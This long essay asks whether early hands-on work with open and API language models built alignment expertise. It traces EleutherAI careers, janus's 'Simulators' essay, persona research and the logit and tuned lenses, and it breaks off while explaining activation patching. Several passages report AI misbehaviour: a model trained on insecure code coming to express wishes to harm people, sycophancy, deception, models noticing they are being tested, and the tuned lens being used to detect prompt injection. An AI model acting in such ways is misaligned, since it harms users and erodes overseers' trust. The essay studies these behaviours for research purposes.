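EleutherAI wrote that it was no longer in a good position to do alignment research outside interpretability after many of its alignment researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI. The group still had its code, its weights and a searchable record of nearly every conversation, but it lacked the people who knew what to do with them. Part of the problem was surely that it had too few people, but we would also expect something like this if much of the expertise was in people's heads.

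### The institute and its later work

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. In its second retrospective, it counted 28 papers, dozens of models and ten codebases from the previous 18 months, and said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full time. The number of papers is a poor measure of alignment expertise. It includes work that other organisations led, such as a replication of the protein-folding system AlphaFold2, in which EleutherAI called its own part minor. None of the five papers that EleutherAI highlighted was mainly about alignment.

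Funders of alignment research had similar reservations at first. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, declined to fund EleutherAI because most of its research looked like capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. Someone involved in the decision said the fund was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. Later, Open Philanthropy recommended a $2.6 million grant over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research.

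That research had grown quickly once planning for the institute began, and by early 2023 nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers. Their projects included the Tuned Lens, a method for reading a model's developing prediction from its intermediate layers. Biderman and two others had begun it in early 2022 and then left it, partly because one of them was starting a company. Nora Belrose, who had joined after a friend told her about the interpretability work on the server, picked it up and turned it into several further projects. The earlier members probably helped her mainly by providing an unfinished idea and somewhere to work on it. She became head of interpretability, although she had not been there for GPT-Neo or GPT-J.

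By late 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and had produced over 200 papers. Its safety researchers were developing safeguards for open-weight models that would still work after someone downloaded and retrained the model. They were also studying deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and models' awareness of being tested. Another group was still studying how a model's internal structure develops during training, which EleutherAI calls interpretability over time. The organisation lasted, but that is weak evidence about the volunteers of 2020, because an institute can keep its name and interests while replacing most of its people.

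### Conjecture and its change of policy

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour and launched it in London in March 2022. At EleutherAI, Leahy had found that volunteers won't do boring work unless they are paid, so Conjecture was a for-profit company with investors. It began with three founders and five employees and had 18 full-time staff by early 2023.

In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni and former independent researchers. It proposed to use its "hands-on experience from EleutherAI" to train and study advanced models without making the most powerful ones more powerful. This is about as direct a claim as anyone in the group made that the earlier experience would carry over, and the plans match that experience. One was to develop interpretability methods that would work on models with many billions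 of weights, for example by finding and changing particular facts inside a model. Another was to treat GPT-like models as simulators of many different characters rather than as agents with their own goals. But the announcement also advertised jobs, and it described plans rather than results, so it is weak evidence that the experience helped.

Conjecture also decided to keep its research private by default. Staff would review each piece before publication for information that would be dangerous to spread, and the company would release models only case by case. Some readers asked about the apparent reversal, because people at Conjecture had earlier made GPT-Neo and GPT-J public. Conjecture replied that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. Conjecture still thought that giving researchers weights would help alignment and interpretability more than it would speed up dangerous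 AI. It acknowledged that its position had changed somewhat, but argued that keeping research private by default made it less likely that researchers would have to limit the damage after publishing.

The policy makes these careers harder to judge from the outside. Someone who published little at Conjecture may have achieved little, or may have written a good deal that only colleagues saw. Counting papers would make former volunteers who stayed in open research look more productive than those who didn't. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

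### What members said they gained

When he stepped down from EleutherAI, Leahy wrote that it had been invaluable in giving him the skills and friendships he needed for his next steps. The statement, which EleutherAI printed in its second retrospective, is probably the most quotable evidence that early access built expertise, but he didn't say which skills he meant or how he would have managed without them. He had already rebuilt GPT-2, so he didn't arrive as a beginner. He was also writing a farewell to friends, so he would be unlikely to say he could have learned it all somewhere else.

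Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who worked on GPT-NeoX-20B and later on Pythia, said in the 2021 retrospective that he had found his first stable job largely thanks to friends he made in the group. Collins's laser builders also made progress through people they knew. Contacts are a real benefit, but they make careers weaker evidence of skill, because a person can get an alignment job through a friend without being any better at alignment than another applicant.

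Purohit joined EleutherAI out of curiosity, annoyed that he couldn't get access to GPT-3. He said the group's focus on alignment led him to think about AI safety for the first time, so at least one person came for the models and became interested in safety afterwards. He credited the group's focus for this, though, and not anything he had seen a model do.

Other members described more practical lessons. Laurence Golding, a web developer, spent a month collecting and processing data, and learned how much drudgery goes into a research paper and how badly some methods work on new datasets. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, went from reading messages on the server to helping develop GPT-NeoX and writing papers in about five months.

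The most detailed account of a changed career came from Wes Brown, who already knew a lot about supercomputers. He was looking for an alternative to existing AI storytelling programs and loaded GPT-Neo onto a small Nvidia computer. According to his account, which EleutherAI quotes, he then joined the developers of NovelAI, a writing product that used EleutherAI's models. He later helped set up the network for training GPT-NeoX-20B, and then built a commercial service for running models. Access to weights clearly mattered at the start, but it led to a career in computing infrastructure, and he said nothing about alignment.

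Belrose made the strongest claim about what would have happened otherwise. She said EleutherAI's computers and volunteers had let her do a lot of work she "definitely couldn't have done otherwise". It is reasonable to believe her about the computers. But she was talking about late 2022, when open models were already fairly common, so her remark is better evidence for the value of shared resources and colleagues than for the value of an early start.

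### Twelve careers

The table follows twelve people who worked on open models before 2024. Most of the moves come from EleutherAI's own retrospectives.

| Person | Early paper or project | Next employer or role | Kind of work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | The Pile (a training dataset), GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | Conjecture; ControlAI from 2026 | Alignment research, then campaigning |
| Sid Black | The Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | Conjecture | Alignment research |
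| Leo Gao | The Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | OpenAI | Alignment research |
| Stella Biderman | The Pile, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI's institute | Interpretability and open models |
| Shivanshu Purohit | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI's institute | Pythia, for interpretability |
| Nora Belrose | Tuned Lens | EleutherAI's institute | Interpretability |
| Ben Wang | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B | OpenAI | Language models |
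| Louis Castricato | VQGAN-CLIP (image generation), preference learning | CarperAI | Tools for training models on human judgements |
| Katherine Crowson | VQGAN-CLIP | Stability AI | Image generation |
| Tanishq Abraham | Research at EleutherAI | MedARC | Medical uses of AI |
| Wes Brown | Computing network for GPT-NeoX-20B | NovelAI and goose.ai | Infrastructure |
| Igor Ostrovsky | Tuned Lens | His own company | Not stated |

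Six of the twelve went into alignment or interpretability research, or stayed to do it. Castricato could count as a seventh. His group wanted every laboratory to be able to train models on human judgements, which companies do partly to make models do what people intend and partly to make them sell.

Gao and Wang both worked on EleutherAI's models and then went to OpenAI, where Gao continued his alignment research and Wang worked on language models. Similar experience evidently prepared them well for different jobs. Early access may therefore have given people general skill with large models, which they then applied according to their interests. If so, an assessment of its benefits for alignment should also account for the people it trained for capabilities work.

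These moves are evidence that employers expected the volunteers to be good at the work. They are much weaker evidence that the volunteers' skills carried over to frontier models, the most capable of their time. That would have to show in their later work on those models, but EleutherAI's retrospectives mostly name people's new employers without describing what they did there.

Deciding who belongs in such a table is also difficult, because EleutherAI had no formal membership and people can reasonably disagree about who was a member. For example, in 2023 Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread on EleutherAI's server about sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's activations into more understandable parts. The project moved there, and three of the resulting paper's five authors chose to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. Another researcher was surprised to see EleutherAI claim the paper,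 because he had thought it mainly supplied computing time.

### The people who are hard to find

Half of the people in the table ended up in alignment or interpretability, but that doesn't mean half of EleutherAI did. Successful people are easier to find. Suppose 100 people practised on early models and 10 of them went into alignment. If a search finds nine of those 10, because they publish and give interviews, but only nine of the other 90, half of the people it finds will be in alignment, compared with a tenth of the full group.

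Such a search would miss many people at EleutherAI. Many members never took part in a project, and Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who started enthusiastically but then drifted away or failed to deliver what they had promised. Horace He, one of the early contributors, wrote in 2021 that the people who stuck around had nothing in common except an interest in advancing AI research. That was probably true, but it leaves out the people who lost interest and left.

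Author lists allow a fairer test because they were compiled for another purpose. "The Pile" had 12 authors and "GPT-NeoX-20B" had 17, with seven people on both, for a total of 22. According to EleutherAI's retrospectives, Leahy, Black and Gao were doing alignment research elsewhere, and Biderman and Purohit were running the institute and working on Pythia. Wang went to OpenAI to work on language models, and Jason Phang was studying ways of adapting them. The retrospectives give no later job for the other 15.

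Between 5 and 20 of these 22 authors (23% to 91%) were in alignment or interpretability by early 2023, depending on how many of the 15 went into either field. The true share is probably well below 91%, since EleutherAI readily reported such moves. But 23% may be too low, because EleutherAI also wrote that "many" of its alignment researchers had left and named only a few. Even a complete count would cover only people who had stayed long enough to become authors.

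### Were they already worried about AI?

Self-selection is a bigger problem, because better records of who went where wouldn't remove it. People may have looked for language models to work with because they already worried about AI, and they might have gone into alignment research even without the models.

Leahy fits this description well. He withheld his copy of GPT-2 over safety concerns a year before EleutherAI existed. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important. GPT-J is therefore an unlikely source of the founders' interest in alignment. It is more plausible that the models gave them the ability to act on that interest. In 2019, Leahy was concerned about safety and had completed one student project, and by 2022 he was able to help run a company that trained and studied large models.

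Conversation on EleutherAI's server is another possible cause of these career moves. Someone could read the alignment channels for a year, join the reading groups, meet Leahy and Gao, and apply for a job without working with a model's weights. EleutherAI's projects drew people to the server, so access to models may have mattered indirectly. But in that case the models gave people a reason to gather, and a different shared project might have done that nearly as well.

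### Following everyone from the start

A full list of members, with a record of what each did afterwards, would settle some of this. Researchers could build a rough one because EleutherAI did almost all of its work in public, searchable text channels. They could list everyone who posted in a project or alignment channel before the end of 2021 and record whether each person trained models, ran them or only talked. Then they could look up each person's work every year afterwards, including people who went into unrelated jobs. They would lose track of a few members who used pseudonyms, and would have to report how many.

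Such a list would give the share of members who entered alignment, which nobody can currently work out. Researchers could also use it to compare members who worked on models with members who only joined the discussions. The comparison would be fairer if limited to people who hadn't worried about AI before joining, which old posts would often reveal. If the model builders went into alignment much more often, or did better work once there, practice would probably explain some of the difference. If the two groups did equally well, being part of the community would look more important than having access to the weights.

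The builders would still have chosen to build, and they were presumably keener or more able to begin with. The numbers would also be small, since EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports just over 200 active members a month even in late 2026. Everyone on the list would have had access to the same models, so researchers couldn't use it to learn what similar people did without that access. To measure the head start, they would need a second list of people who wanted to work on language models in 2020 but had to wait.

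## Exploring GPT-3 by hand, and what later research took from it

Career histories rarely show what early users learned from the models, but the writer who goes by janus wrote down what they thought they had learned from GPT-3. They never had access to its weights. Their essay "Simulators" appeared in September 2022, while they were working at Conjecture. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited it in an account of why AI assistants behave as they do. At least one idea from experimenting with GPT-3 was therefore still being cited when models were far more capable, though it is less clear whether the skill behind the idea carried over too.

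### Hundreds of hours with Loom

In the summer of 2020, janus was doing amateur research in optics when an old school friend showed them GPT-3. janus first used the model in AI Dungeon and later through OpenAI's API, spending hundreds of hours with it by an acquaintance's estimate. Researchers at the time mostly tested GPT-3 on short questions with one right answer, while janus mostly kept extending a single text, sometimes for hundreds of pages.

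They built a tool for this called Loom. The user enters an opening, generates several continuations and picks one to continue from, so the text grows into a tree. By comparing continuations, the user can see whether a strange answer is typical or a fluke, which is impossible with only one. Buck Shlegeris, who wanted more people to study models by watching them, had also written himself an interface that showed several samples for each prompt. Regular users apparently found it hard to judge a model from a single sample.

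But Loom can also mislead its users. Suppose half of all continuations are good, and a story needs 20 good ones in a row. Without selection, the model would produce such a story about once in a million attempts. A user who sees five continuations at each step, and picks a good one whenever there is one, will succeed about half the time. After a year of this, a user might know well what GPT-3 could write with guidance but have a poor sense of what it usually wrote.

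The most striking example of janus's work has this problem. In a chapter they generated for a Harry Potter fan novel, Professor Quirrell describes magical books that hold many possible stories at once and seems close to guessing what is writing him. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* itself calls this a rigged demo. Janus had spent a long time choosing among branches, and the blog then quoted the best parts.

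Other observations needed less selection. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a word or sentence, then generated a statement that the text came from a language model. Its training text included web pages about GPT-2, some of which quoted GPT-2 repeating itself, so the most likely way to continue a page of repetition was to discuss language models. This could explain the behavior without assuming that GPT-3 was self-aware.

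Asking what sort of document a text would come from also helped get better answers. Janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like a tutorial for Python's sorting command. The results beat those in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. This is better evidence of skill than hours of use, because janus and OpenAI used the same model. However, janus could try many prompts and write about the ones that worked, and nobody gave the same task to a beginner.

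### One system, many characters

Suppose a base model receives the opening of a story in which a detective questions a liar. To continue it well, the model has to use the same weights to predict both the detective's questions and the liar's evasions. The aims of catching the liar and of escaping belong to the characters, who disappear if the scene changes, so it would be odd to attribute either aim to the model.

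Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. They compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to students sitting an exam. One student's failure doesn't show that the laws of physics rule out passing, because the same laws govern the students who pass. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 might only show that the prompt had led the model to simulate a character who would get it wrong. Astral Codex Ten retells janus's example of a user who got a poor answer from GPT-3, then a good one after asking how a very intelligent AI would answer.

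Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had mostly imagined agents with their own goals, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions truthfully. GPT-3 could imitate all of these but wasn't reliably any of them. Janus proposed that a good enough predictor could simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to its own. They also thought such a predictor had no particular reason to make its own task easier, for example by steering a conversation towards predictable topics. During this kind of training, the model only predicts existing text, so it is never rewarded for the consequences of something it wrote.

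The essay's central idea had appeared earlier. Soon after GPT-3 came out, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that could take the shape of many different agents, a comparison janus quotes. Janus later added a note acknowledging that a separate paper, "Social Simulacra", discussed GPT in similar terms. Long practice with GPT-3 may have contributed more to the detail and confidence of janus's account than to its central idea.

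One reviewer on the forum LessWrong at first found "Simulators" underwhelming because its points seemed obvious to anyone who had worked with GPT models, but valued it more on reflection. The reviewer had often felt that other people's claims about GPT were wrong, but couldn't name the mistake until they read the essay. That feeling is close to what Collins calls tacit knowledge. The review also supports janus's remark that people usually notice the properties described in the essay only after a lot of experience generating text, though newcomers can now read the essay instead.

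### What the essay left out

"Simulators" came out shortly before ChatGPT, after which most people met language models as helpful assistants. It is mainly about base models and left the effects of assistant training largely for later. A reader complained about this at the time, and Janus replied that the topic was a high priority and that a separate project at Conjecture was working on it.

The account extends most easily by treating the assistant as one more character. The blogger nostalgebraist described ChatGPT as GPT simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant, and Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this description made the idea sink in for him. On this view, rewarding the model for good answers teaches it to play one character nearly all the time, and rewarding it for claiming to be Darth Vader would have taught it to claim that instead.

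Janus had already noticed that an older version of GPT-3, when asked for a random number, gave varied answers, including some that weren't numbers, while a version trained with human feedback almost always chose 63. With a different wording of the request, the newer version would fixate on some other number. According to Astral Codex Ten, it did this even when both models had the same temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Nobody had set out to teach it that 63 was a good random number. Janus discovered this pattern entirely through the query service, and the observation was useful, but without the weights or training records, an outside user could only guess which part of the training was responsible.

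Some mathematics helps to show why such training might narrow a model's answers. Developers often reward a model for good outputs while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. Let p(x) be the original probability of an output x, r(x) its reward, and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible result of this training gives x a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

When β is 1, this works like an ordinary update on evidence, as if the model had been given text that made some characters more likely and others less. That is easy to reconcile with the simulator account. But janus pointed out that laboratories used much smaller penalties, such as 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.01, they stay almost equally likely with β at 1, but with β at 0.001 the one with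 the higher reward becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Janus added that real training stops well before this optimum, so the formula can't predict exactly what a given assistant will do.

Assistant training also weakens Janus's argument about incentives, which offered reassurance only about models trained purely to predict text. During assistant training, the model writes answers and its developers reward some of them, so it could in principle learn to pursue the reward.

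### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky raised the most prominent objection. He asked readers to imagine a web page that gives the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The person who made the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the text from left to right would have to factor the product, which is very hard. Predicting human text can therefore require more ability than any human used in writing it, and calling the model an imitator of humans could make people underestimate what training pushes it towards. One LessWrong reviewer thought this showed that the core thesis of "Simulators" was wrong, and that many people had confidently drawn false conclusions from the essay.

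Janus had made a similar point, though, arguing that something able to predict everyone would be more formidable than any person it predicts. Defenders also separated two meanings of "GPT is a simulator". The modest one is that repeatedly drawing words from GPT works like a simulation whose state is the text so far. The ambitious one is that GPT contains a model of the physical Earth and runs it forward to predict what somebody would type. Defenders held only the modest view, and janus later said that the essay's actual claims were mostly obvious and uncontroversial. This answers the charge that the essay is false, but it also means the essay discovered less.

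Another critic thought it was a mistake to look for the true nature of GPT, because "GPT" describes a way of training a network, and experiments are needed to find out what sort of thing that training produces. Janus replied that something can belong to several categories at once, and that "simulator" was meant as a broader category that includes GPT.

Janus also made a factual error about the Decision Transformer, a system that learns to act by predicting records of past behaviour. They used it as their best example of a predictor outdoing the behaviour it learned from, and said it had matched the best existing methods after learning from random behaviour. A researcher who had run this experiment on simulated robots replied that with random data it reached only 4% of the performance it got with expert data. Janus's claims about GPT-3 held up better than this claim about a different kind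 of system, as we would expect if exploring GPT-3 by hand had built knowledge of particular models more than general judgement about AI.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* challenges the idea that pure prediction gives a model no influence over what it predicts. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation in conversation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which then become training text for the next model. Training will reinforce whatever computation produced the explanation. Over several generations, training could therefore favour computations that make the world's text more like their own output, even if nobody trains a model with rewards. Janus's argument had considered only one round of training at a time, so it left out this feedback loop. The loop is slow, and it doesn't show that any single base model wants anything.

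Astral Codex Ten wasn't sure that the account offered any insight into alignment that people couldn't get by thinking about agents directly. If a simulated agent can be dangerous, researchers still have to make it safe.

### Laboratory work on personas

The clearest case of later research drawing on janus's essay "Simulators" is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026), which proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah don't claim the idea is original, and they credit janus's essay along with five other works published between 2022 and 2025. They cite only janus and a 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas when they introduce the idea that predicting text requires a model of the people in it. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Persona selection model*,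 mentions only ideas "discussed by many others". The explainer *LLMs roleplay characters* recommends "Simulators" as further reading, together with an essay by nostalgebraist and the Anthropic paper.

So Anthropic's researchers drew on janus's essay as well as other sources, but the citation doesn't show that they needed the essay to reach their view. They have spent years working with their own models, and they say the view fits their experience.

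They also have much better evidence than janus had. In one experiment they describe, a model trained to write insecure code began expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This makes more sense if the model infers what sort of character would secretly sabotage a user's program than if training only teaches separate habits. When researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the wider bad behaviour went away, presumably because a helpful character would do as the user asked.

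The simulator account fits this result well, but janus didn't predict it in "Simulators". Explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it, particularly with an account this flexible. For instance, when someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. That may be right, but similar explanations could reconcile the account with many other odd results.

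Other teams found signs of characters inside the models. As Marks and colleagues report, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study versions of GPT-4o that had picked up broad misbehaviour from narrow training. They found a feature of the activations that controlled much of the misbehaviour and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant Axis" that existed before assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional humans.

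All three teams needed to look inside a model, which AI Dungeon didn't allow. Their results support the idea that assistants draw on characters learned earlier. But the results aren't evidence that janus influenced the research, because a researcher could find a feature for villains in a misbehaving model without having read about simulators.

Part of the old practice still applies directly. When the Anthropic team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued the text as though the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, instead of writing a poem. A regular user of GPT-3 would recognise this behaviour at once, while someone who had only used chatbots might think the model was broken.

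Another result fits the original account less well. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. One task was a harmless probability problem, and the other was to help poison a city's water. Because the model was completing the user's words, a neutral simulator should have given heads and tails about the same probability. Claude gave 88% to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. The preference held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model mostly stayed near even.

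Dumas, in *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, connects this with janus's stories in which a character writes in a magic book and so changes what happens next. The similarity is suggestive, but the mechanisms differ. The character's words in the magic book become part of the text the model is continuing. In the coin test, the Assistant hadn't written anything yet, so its preferences must have affected the prediction through the weights. Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They describe a range of views, from the model being a neutral engine that runs the Assistant to it being an alien agent that only plays the part.

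### Did players discover step-by-step prompting?

AI Dungeon may also have contributed an early form of step-by-step prompting. GPT-3 usually failed at multiplication when asked for the answer outright. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, players and early users of the query service got round this in July 2020 by setting up a conversation with a fictional character and leading the character through the problem one step at a time. Academics later published similar methods under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought".

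Gwern gives a simple model of why writing out the steps of a problem helps. If a problem takes n steps and the system gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability Pⁿ. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, which raises P, and a small increase in P can make a correct answer much more likely. With five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%.

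The AI Dungeon players probably found the method first. An early LessWrong post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, preserves an example of it. In the post's discussion, the prompts' writer admits that they were hard to find and recalls almost giving up several times, which suggests skill more than luck. But the accounts that credit AI Dungeon are less independent than their number suggests, because people retelling the story have pointed back to comments by Gwern, an early enthusiast who had himself publicised the discovery. The Atlantic also covered it in April 2026, in an article by Reisner that appears in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* under the title "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". That title goes rather far, since the players found a way of prompting, whereas developers trained later reasoning models to work through problems at length.

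Even if the players came first, the academics may have learned nothing from them. Gwern's page says that EleutherAI and then several academic groups "rediscovered" the method, with the quotation marks in the original, but it doesn't establish what those groups already knew. It also says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the method widely, while others heard that people kept it from spreading for some time. If the later groups found it independently, the players' lead of more than a year did little for anyone outside their circle.

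The academics also measured the effect, which the players hadn't done. Giving Google's PaLM model examples with the reasoning written out raised its score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 58.1%.

Newcomers also rediscovered smaller tricks. The makers of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of poems written by an OpenAI base model, found that naming a poet as the author worked better than asking for a poem in that poet's style, and that including several poems in the prompt helped. Gwern, who had published much the same advice in 2020, noticed that they didn't seem to have read it. Their rediscovery is a good sign that the tricks worked, and it suggests that people could learn them without three years' practice.

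### Can explorers predict the next model?

If hundreds of hours with GPT-3 built real understanding, the people who spent them should be better than others at predicting what a model will do. In a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), William_S proposed three ways to test this. An explorer could look through BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and predict which ones models would be able to do. They could bet that models would reach a certain score on one task before reaching a certain score on another. Or they could predict what share of a model's answers to a single prompt would have some property, then generate many answers and count.

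Shlegeris thought these were reasonable but perhaps too hard, and too high-level for much of what he cared about. He was more interested in questions such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name that last appeared 100 tokens ago rather than 50. Neither of them reported results in that exchange.

Nate Soares set a harder test when Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, asked him what alignment results would impress him. One of Soares's examples was understanding models well enough to predict precisely the abilities and quirks of the next generation before running it. He warned that such knowledge might help people build more powerful models before it helped with alignment. He also said, in Bensinger's paraphrase, that nobody had managed to predict the specific abilities of new systems or the specific ways of exploiting them.

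The history of these explorers mostly supports his view. By Gwern's account, nobody predicted step-by-step prompting, and users found it by trying things after GPT-3 was out. Janus had been thrilled to play with much weaker text generators in the 2010s, but that experience didn't prepare them for GPT-3. They said they had never thought about what would happen if such systems kept improving, which they called a huge mistake and recognized only after using GPT-3.

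They may have done better later. OpenAI gave janus access to the base model behind GPT-4, which very few outsiders had, and janus reported that it was extremely sensitive to small oddities in a prompt and good at inferring things about whoever wrote it. Gwern said he had noticed hints of this in GPT-3 and wasn't surprised, but he said so after reading about it, and hindsight may have made it seem less surprising. Marks and colleagues judged their own theory in a similarly informal way. They felt it had not become a worse guide to assistants during 2025, although training had changed a good deal.

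A fair test would be inexpensive. Researchers could recruit experienced GPT-3 explorers and comparable newcomers, give both groups the same published information about an unreleased model, and record their forecasts before anyone ran it. With 400 sampled answers to each prompt, the measured share would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a good forecast from a poor one. The researchers could also ask for forecasts about GPT-3, which the explorers already knew, to see whether their skill transfers. An explorer who did well on GPT-3 but no better than a newcomer on the new model would have learned a lot about GPT-3 but little that applied to the new one.

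The explorers' predictions should also have to beat a simple trend line, which anyone can make by plotting scores against model size and extending the curve, even with no feel for language models. Explorers would have the best chance of beating it on quirks like the fixation on 63, which no benchmark measured.

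## Interpretability methods first built on GPT-2 and other open models

Janus could only see what GPT-3 wrote. People who had the weights of GPT-2, a much weaker model, could also study how it arrived at its predictions, and some of the methods they developed are still in use. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a way of reading concepts that Claude is using but hasn't written down. It refines an idea that a blogger first tried on GPT-2 in 2020. It is harder to show that the skills people gained from the early open models also lasted, since researchers can use an idea without having practised on those models.

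### Reading a prediction before the model finishes it

GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in a text, and every layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

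In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist tried taking this last step early, after each of the layers in turn. They named the method the logit lens, because "logit" is the technical word for a token's score. If h is the activation after some layer and W is the unembedding matrix, then

LogitLens(h) = norm(h) · W,

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its last step. The formula treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing.

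In a toy model with invented values, an activation has two numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and there is no rescaling. The unembedding matrix gives "a" the weights (3, 0), "London" the weights (2, 2) and "Paris" the weights (0, 3). A word's score is the first number in the activation times the word's first weight, plus the second number times its second weight. The text so far is "The capital of France is".

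| After layer | Activation | Score for "a" | Score for "London" | Score for "Paris" | Top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 0 | "a" (71%) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 3 | "London" (58%) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 3 | 8 | 9 | "Paris" (73%) |

A user of this model would see only the last row, but with the lens a researcher can also see that "London" was ahead after layer 2.

The real GPT-2 gave similar results. When nostalgebraist ran part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract through it, the early guesses after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", they included "million", although the correct word was "billion". The first few layers sometimes produced nonsense. After that, the guesses tended to be the right kind of word and then gradually improved, often getting close to the final answer well before the last layer.

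The early guesses almost never looked like the input, which puzzled nostalgebraist. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, and "plasma" became the top guess only in the last few layers. Two readers suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. This showed that the early layers had preserved "plasma" much better than it first seemed, which cleared up some of the confusion. So nostalgebraist learned both from having the weights and from discussing them with other people.

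The discovery of the logit lens is good evidence that access to open models produced findings. By their own account, nostalgebraist noticed the effect while working with GPT-2 and had not seen anyone else describe it. Nobody could have found it through OpenAI's service for GPT-3. The method later became something that students learn. In a teaching chapter, Bau Lab, a university research group, calls it the first attempt to interpret the inside of a GPT-like model and attributes it to an anonymous blog post. That is slightly generous, since nostalgebraist mentioned earlier work on attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens.

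### What the tuned lens corrected

In May 2021, nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on other models and found that it mostly failed on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. Keeping the model's last layer in place helped a great deal with some models but only partly fixed the problem on GPT-Neo. Researchers therefore needed a second open model to discover that some apparent findings about language models were specific to GPT-2.

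Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The logit lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. For most layers of GPT-Neo, its average prediction differed from the model's final one by 4 to 5 bits on a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits. On two other open models, the lens's top prediction was often the current input token.

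There are two likely reasons. Later layers may add roughly the same amount to every activation, whatever the text, so that an activation makes little sense without it. Layers may also store the same information in different ways. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

A is a matrix that converts one layer's way of storing information into the last layer's, and b is a list of numbers to add, the same for every input. Researchers keep the model unchanged and adjust only A and b until the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Suppose layer 3 of the toy model adds (0, 2) to every activation. After this training, the tuned lens would also add (0, 2), so it would already predict "Paris" after layer 2.

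The corrected lens predicted the final output much better on models of up to 20 billion weights. A lens trained on LLaMA also worked on Vicuna, a chat model that others had made by retraining LLaMA. It fitted slightly worse than a lens trained for Vicuna on general text, and about as well on assistant conversations. The team could also use the sequence of guesses to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model), often with nearly perfect accuracy.

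The team mainly drew on the idea published in 2020 and nostalgebraist's report of where it failed. The team also relied on having many open models to compare. Weights weren't always enough. Meta had not released the text it used to check its OPT models, so a member of the OPT team had to help train the lens for those models.

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

A lens can show what an activation would predict, but not which parts of the network put the information there. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) investigated this for one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version that Shlegeris, one of the paper's five authors, had been studying at Redwood. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated 100,000 such examples from 15 templates, and GPT-2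 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

They concentrated on attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. To find the ones that mattered, they used activation patching:

1. Run the model on one text and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second text, but overwrite one activation with the value saved from the first.
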